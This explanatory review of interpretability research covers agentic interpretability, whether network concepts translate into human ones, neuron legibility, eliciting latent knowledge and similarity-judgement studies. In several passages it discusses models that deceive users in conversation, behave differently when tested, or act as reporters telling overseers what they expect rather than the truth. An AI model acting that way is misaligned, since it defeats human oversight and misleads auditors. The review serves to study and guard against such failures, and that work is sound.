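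### The model as teacher

In a later paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help its user understand it through conversation. They call this agentic interpretability, and they require that the model take the initiative in explaining, that the explanation develop over several turns, and that the model keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user should gradually become better at anticipating the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internals.

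Their examples are hypothetical. A language model with AlphaZero's chess ability might notice that a player understands sacrifices but gets lost in complex positions. It could introduce a new word, "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters had no such help. They saw AlphaZero's calculations but couldn't ask what would happen after a different move.

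This flexibility makes the method hard to evaluate. A researcher can run an automated pipeline on the same feature a hundred times and compare the scores. In a conversation, the user's answers determine what the model explains next, so they are part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users with similar training may still need different explanations, and small changes in wording can change what the model says next. Researchers therefore can't easily repeat a session with one change and attribute the new result to it. They also can't improve the method without people taking part. And if the knowledge is superhuman, a user may be unable to tell whether the lesson is right.

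Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for the user during development, but they think tests with real people remain essential. One test is to give the learner new cases and compare the learner's predictions with the model's actual behaviour. If the model's lesson is that it rates flowery responses highly, the learner would predict its ratings of responses they haven't discussed. A false lesson should lead to predictions that don't match the actual ratings. Where there are no right answers to compare with, researchers could measure whether the learner gets better at a task, for instance whether a chess player's rating goes up.

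The method also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues consider it less suitable for high-stakes work with models that might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a model could use it to mislead the user. They recommend inspective methods for finding hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while disabling or amplifying parts of it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions revealed. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery, but haven't tested it.

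A cooperative model can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they succeed or fail. Even the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain their own behaviour made confident false claims. Testing the learner's predictions would catch many of these errors, but not if a model behaved differently during the test than afterwards.

### Copying the moves, and the cost of lessons

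A learner might predict the right moves without having learned the concept. For example, a player who noticed that AlphaZero often advances pawns at the edge of the board could try this whenever a puzzle looked unclear, and would sometimes be right. Schut and colleagues' players couldn't have memorised the answers, because the final puzzles were new, and some of their comments suggest that they understood the reasons for AlphaZero's moves. But the grandmaster who found the right move for the concept about space missed the ideas behind it, so a correct answer can come from partial understanding.

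A harder test would include positions that look typical of a concept but in which the usual move is a mistake. A player who had only learned to make that move out of habit would get these wrong. Researchers could also ask players to predict AlphaZero's reply after a change to the position, such as removing the pawn that makes the queen sacrifice work. Even a player who passed might be relying on a different concept that happens to lead to the same moves. That would be a problem for someone who wants to know how AlphaZero works, though not for someone who only wants to play better chess.

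Teaching is also slow. Testing 13 concepts took four of the world's best players, who had to analyse each position in depth, whereas automated pipelines describe millions of SAE features. Student networks can reduce the work by screening out concepts that don't help them on new examples. Schut and colleagues warn, however, that teaching a network may differ from teaching a person. The screening might therefore keep concepts that a grandmaster couldn't understand and discard others that a grandmaster could.

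## The conjecture that a network's concepts can be translated into human ones

Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's play, or any other network's behavior, depends on concepts that no person could learn. Most interpretability researchers work as if the important concepts can be put into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stated this assumption as a conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

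### Machine concepts, human concepts and the remainder

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the set of concepts that a machine uses, C_M, from the set that people understand, C_H. The difference between them, C_M \ C_H, contains the machine concepts that people don't understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which affect what the machine computes but can't be translated into human terms.

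The set of human concepts, C_H, changes over time. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. By this standard, the waves that a small network uses to add numbers became human concepts, at the latest, when Nanda and colleagues described them. An alien concept must stay outside C_H whatever people learn, so failing to describe a concept is not enough to show that it is alien.

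According to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, this is true of most of the important behaviour. People may use notes, tools and as much time as they need.

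Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture with a result from computer science, that a universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps some intelligences are universal explainers in the same sense. But simulation is much easier than understanding, since anyone with enough paper could carry out a network's multiplications by hand and learn nothing about why it gives its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves treat understanding as a kind of compression, in which a short explanation lets someone reproduce or predict many observations, so a long calculation by hand wouldn't count.

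They leave the complexity class undefined, which makes the strong form hard to refute. If someone found a concept that people couldn't grasp, a defender could say that the machine belonged to a higher class. They also give no arguments that either form is true, and ask other researchers to formalise the principle and then try to prove it.

### Whether interpretability depends on the principle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the principle is false. This follows most easily if the aim is a complete explanation. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the real ones, and they want a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. A single concept that couldn't be translated into human ones would leave a gap.

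Many uses of interpretability don't need a complete chain. An auditor who wants to know whether the concept of reward-model biases is active in a model needs to recognise only that concept and can ignore thousands of others. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues stay valid when part of the network is unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model may need less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. Alien concepts would therefore limit what researchers can achieve, but they wouldn't necessarily make the whole field fail.

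The weak principle wouldn't be enough for every purpose either. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts and 990 of them have good translations. If the other ten matter only when the model decides whether to report its own mistakes, most of its important behaviour is understandable, but an auditor still can't explain the behaviour that matters most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained, but a rare decision would hardly affect that measure.

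Even a full set of translations could leave the network's computation hard to understand. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives an example in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Both concepts are familiar, but the danger would be in their combination, and a network has far more combinations of neurons than neurons.

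### Reasons to expect shared concepts

One reason for optimism is that the structure of the world may lead people and networks to similar concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims: a small summary of a physical system usually contains everything about it that matters far away, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same summaries.

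A gas illustrates the first claim. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone who wants to know how hard the air will push on a distant piston needs little more than its temperature and pressure. If X is the full state of the air, S is the summary and Y is what happens far away, the claim is that

P(Y | X, S) ≈ P(Y | S)

Once we know the summary, the remaining details hardly improve our prediction. Computing something like temperature would help a program trained to predict the piston's behavior, even if nobody had taught it the word "temperature".

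"Tree" is plausibly a concept of this kind, since knowing that something is a tree helps predict its roots, its leaves and how it will look next year. The argument is less convincing for "betrayal", which depends on what people expect from one another. That concept would still help a model trained on human writing, which has to predict people, but not one trained only on chess or protein structures.

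Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not have found all the useful summaries yet. People lived with heat for thousands of years before anyone formulated entropy. A network with more data or computing power might find others that are just as natural but still unknown to us. We could probably learn them, as we learned entropy, but convergence on natural concepts doesn't by itself guarantee that.

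Huh and colleagues made a related proposal in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which suggests that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They checked whether pairs of networks place the same items close together, and found that larger and more capable models tended to agree more, even when one processed images and the other text. Image and language models were still far from complete agreement, and two networks can also agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Agreement between networks would make an explanation of one more useful for others, but it isn't evidence that people can understand what the networks agree about.

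### The claim that neurons are already legible

Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, made a more direct argument in October 2026. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts for lack of space, an idea known as superposition. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that he and other researchers misread the evidence.

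His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. That account predicts responses that the label "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. People already had the concept of a V shape, but they missed it here because they described the images by naming the objects in them.

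Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call the combination arbitrary.

Other neurons take a whole phrase to describe. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. No single English word means that, but an English speaker understands the phrase at once. If most machine concepts are like this, people can easily understand them even without a word for each one.

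In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He says the figures depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

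These choices make the numbers hard to compare with older ones. OpenAI's project had found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, and chance would move a figure from a sample this size by only a few percentage points, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. thezvi objects similarly to comparing 1.7 per cent with 90 per cent, figures that also come from two different models.

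According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples look to him like mixtures of meanings. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Both comments come from an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because labels for most neurons could still explain very little of how the neurons work together.

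Sharkey and colleagues warned that people can often find a plausible meaning for an arbitrary direction. An investigator who keeps looking for an idea that unifies the inputs will sometimes find one by luck, so the idea has to predict something new.

### Tests of neuron descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues supplied such predictions a month later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used agents to describe neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge given only the description could tell text that activated a neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time, but this comparison is easy because random text rarely resembles the description.

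Another of their tests reveals more about the network. Switching off a neuron makes the network's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This result applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions name something that the neurons respond to, though a successful example doesn't rule out other, unrelated triggers. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine unrelated meanings.

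A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name. Someone who looked only at the inputs might see an arbitrary mix of computer security and religion.

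Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the idea that neurons constantly mix unrelated concepts in their output. It is weaker evidence about alien concepts, because someone has to recognise what two contributions have in common to call them related.

Before Cammarata, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already given a reason to study neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as SAE features do. That makes it more practical to study the network directly, without an SAE's reconstruction errors. But sparsity only means that few units are active, and those units could still represent concepts alien to humans.

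### Doubts that networks use human concepts

Freiesleben wrote before most of this work, mainly about image classifiers, and was sceptical that single units represent human concepts. He held that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the unit changes the concept's role in the prediction.

He applies these conditions to network dissection, a 2017 method that compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region that people labelled as, for example, an aeroplane. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover. The researchers set the threshold for a match at 4 per cent. If each region contains 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 is enough, since 8 divided by 192 is 4.2 per cent. The best examples they showed scored only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units were matched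 to "airplane". In later tests, removing matched units reduced accuracy on the corresponding class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in an extreme case.

Freiesleben concludes that evidence for concepts in single units is very weak. Newer work by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap answers his objection better, because both studies measured effects on the output. But Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to alter many neurons before a model misstated a fact, and that most of those neurons represented something related to that fact. This suggests that a network may store a fact in a form people can understand without any single neuron playing the role that Freiesleben's second condition requires.

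He finds mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts at all. Parts of a trained network are often useful for new tasks, so the network must have learned patterns that hold beyond its original data. Researchers can also take examples with and without a familiar concept, find a direction in the activations that separates them, and change the network's prediction by moving the activations along that direction. This method can't find concepts that people lack, because somebody has to supply the labelled examples.

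Adversarial examples are some evidence against the conjecture. Adding noise that people can't see makes one classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argued that such changes often exploit patterns that people don't use but that do predict the right answer in ordinary images. A texture typical of sweaters might be one such pattern. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. He leaves open whether people could understand them.

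A network might not use concepts at all in the ordinary sense. In earlier work, Freiesleben and colleagues argued that networks only represent conditional probabilities. For a classifier that is penalised equally for every mistake, the best possible answer to an input x is the label y with the highest value of

P(Y = y | X = x)

This formula does not divide the world into objects with properties and relations. Suppose a system has to predict an animal's diet from its weight and tooth length. A zoologist might first decide that the animal is a cat and then infer that it eats meat. The system could instead learn how the probability of each diet varies with the combination of weight and tooth length, and predict the diet from the animal's measurements. None of its steps would then mean "this is a cat", and an explanation that included such a step would be unfaithful even if it always gave the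 right diet.

But the formula describes what a good predictor computes, not how it computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation and the algorithm that achieves it. The network that adds modulo 113 also estimates the probability of each answer, using circles and waves that people can identify and alter. Another network could get the same probabilities by looking them up in a table.

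Which method a network uses probably depends on its data and size. If animals fall into tight clusters, storing the clusters saves a lot of memory, and dividing the animals into kinds summarizes them well. If they vary smoothly, dividing them loses information. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is a mild example of a smooth quantity that feature labels divide awkwardly. People can still understand it because they have mathematics for curves. A density that varies in thousands of directions and has no simpler form would be harder to explain.

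### A translator that says what people would believe

Even if a translation exists, researchers have to train something to produce it. Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and its predictions are good enough that it presumably represents where the diamond is. A second model, the reporter, takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The researchers train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

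Two different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the part of the activations that represents the diamond and reports the location encoded there. A human simulator predicts what the cameras will show and reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | Cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
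| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last case, where people are mistaken. If the training data includes such cases, people will label them "yes", and training will penalise the translator for answering correctly. If researchers leave them out, nothing in the data favours the translator.

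Training might still favour whichever reporter is easier to learn. Translation gets harder as the network's concepts move further from human ones, but simulating a person's beliefs may not. A large gap between C_M and C_H could therefore make the human simulator more likely, even if every concept has a perfect translation. More labels from the same people wouldn't help, because a human simulator predicts those labels perfectly. Better-informed labellers would catch more tricks, but a reporter could learn to simulate them instead.

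The tools in earlier sections face versions of this problem. An NLA's verbalizer is first trained to imitate summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone, so its explanations may describe only what a reader would see in the text. Karvonen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using the measured effects of edits as labels. This works for questions that researchers can settle by running the model, but it is much harder to apply to questions about what a model knows or intends.

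Explanatory Optimism is only the conjecture that a translation exists. Even if it is true, a reporter could still tell people what they expect to hear. Better teaching could help people understand an unfamiliar concept, but to expose a human simulator, researchers need cases in which they know the truth and the people whose beliefs it simulates would be wrong.

### Comparing judgements of similarity

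Psychologists can compare concepts without asking anyone to define them. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a participant is shown a suit, a flamingo and a car and picks the two most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out. Most people would presumably pair the suit with the car, though someone thinking about bright colours might choose differently.

From many such choices, researchers can estimate a list of numbers for each object. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers. A standard model gives the probability of pairing objects i and j, and leaving out k, as

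exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the dimensions are "made by people", "animal" and "moves". The suit has the values (2, 0, 0), the flamingo (0, 2, 1) and the car (2, 0, 1). The similarity is 4 for the suit and car, 1 for the flamingo and car, and 0 for the suit and flamingo. The model predicts that people will pair the suit with the car about 94 per cent of the time. Researchers first fit the numbers to people's choices, then name each dimension by looking at which objects score highly on it.

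With 1,854 objects, there are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, far too many to test. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a check on whether a small sample is enough. The researchers tested every set of three from 48 of the objects and trained their model only on sets that contained at most one of those 48. The model's predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at about 0.90.

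*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, applied the method to language models, some of which can also process images. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements from the models, using the same number of objects as in the human study. These judgements cover less than half a per cent of the possible sets. The fitted model had 66 dimensions, which the researchers found largely interpretable, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in several human brain areas. The researchers conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but aren't identical to them.

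This supports the optimistic case for everyday objects, since models trained on human data can sort them in ways that people recognise. It is much weaker evidence about how the models do this, because researchers derived the 66 dimensions from the models' answers, not from the networks' internal workings. One model might pair the suit with the car because both are manufactured, and another because the words appear in similar texts. If their answers matched, the fitted dimensions would match too.

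The choice of objects also excludes the cases most relevant to alien concepts, because all 1,854 objects already have names. A model could agree with people about all of them and still use unfamiliar concepts to predict computer code, the next move in a chess game or the behaviour of its overseers.

Older results were less favourable. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 18 people each made 200 judgements of this type about 30 reptiles and tools. The researchers also estimated conceptual structure from lists of the objects' features. They found a coherent structure in people but not in the language models of the time. The comparison is much smaller and the models are now old, but the design addresses a weakness of any study that uses one task. Someone who has a concept of a lizard should use it both when listing a lizard's features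 and when comparing it with a hammer.

Testing activations is more direct than testing answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) does this at each layer. The researchers give a model an anchor word and two options, and treat the option whose activation is closer in direction to the anchor's as the model's choice. They then compare this with the majority choice of human raters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly compares activations with more than 450,000 human odd-one-out judgements. A match shows that the network's internal geometry agrees with human judgements, but the network may not use that geometry for anything. To find out, researchers would have to change the geometry and see whether the output changes as predicted.

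Shani and colleagues (2025) asked how people and language models balance two aims that conflict. A few broad categories are economical, but they group together things that differ. Many narrow categories preserve the differences at a higher cost. "Bird" is economical because it covers robins and penguins, and it loses the fact that most people consider a robin a much more typical bird. Shani and colleagues combined the two aims into a single cost:

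cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how much information the categories keep about individual items, distortion is how much the items in a category differ, and β is the weight given to distortion. The models' categories broadly matched human ones, but the models captured differences in typicality poorly, and their categories tended to be more economical than people's.

This finding bears on how good a translation can be. "Bird" might be the right word for a model's category and still mislead a reader about which birds are most typical of it. With one of Hewitt and colleagues' invented words, the reader would at least know that the match is imperfect. People can understand a concept of "bird" in which penguins and robins are equally typical, so the finding doesn't show that the model's categories are beyond human understanding. The result also depends on how the researchers choose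 to score categories. If they measure distortion by distances in the model's own embeddings, categories drawn from those embeddings start with an advantage over human ones.

### When the remainder is noise

Every explanation so far leaves something out, but some of what is left out may be activity that does nothing useful, rather than alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation at maximum precision would capture a lot of noise as well as the pattern. Random variation has no shorter description, so nobody could understand it in their sense, or would need to. A variance score such as an NLA's FVE can't be used to tell whether the unexplained part is noise or alien concepts.

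Removing the remainder is a better test. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, the model got much worse, so what the SAE missed was not all noise. By contrast, when Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the relevant neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

An average like this can hide rare but important effects. If all tokens start with the same loss, a rise of 2.9 per cent could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that the loss tripled on 1.45 per cent of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Those tokens might include the decisions that an auditor cares about. Reporting the largest increases, and the kinds of text where they occur, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

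The result also comes from one model. In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. A larger model may therefore have cleaner neurons and still require a person to interpret far more of them for each token.

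Some plans for using interpretability work only if the part of a network that its features don't explain has no effect on its behaviour. One such plan is to list all of the network's features and check whether each is safe. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the strong assumptions behind this plan are probably false, though weaker versions of many of them probably hold. One commenter says interpretability researchers should have been much more suspicious of the idea that whatever doesn't fit the features behaves like noise. A list of safe features is reassuring only if researchers have also removed everything not on the list and found that the behaviour they are worried about stays the same.
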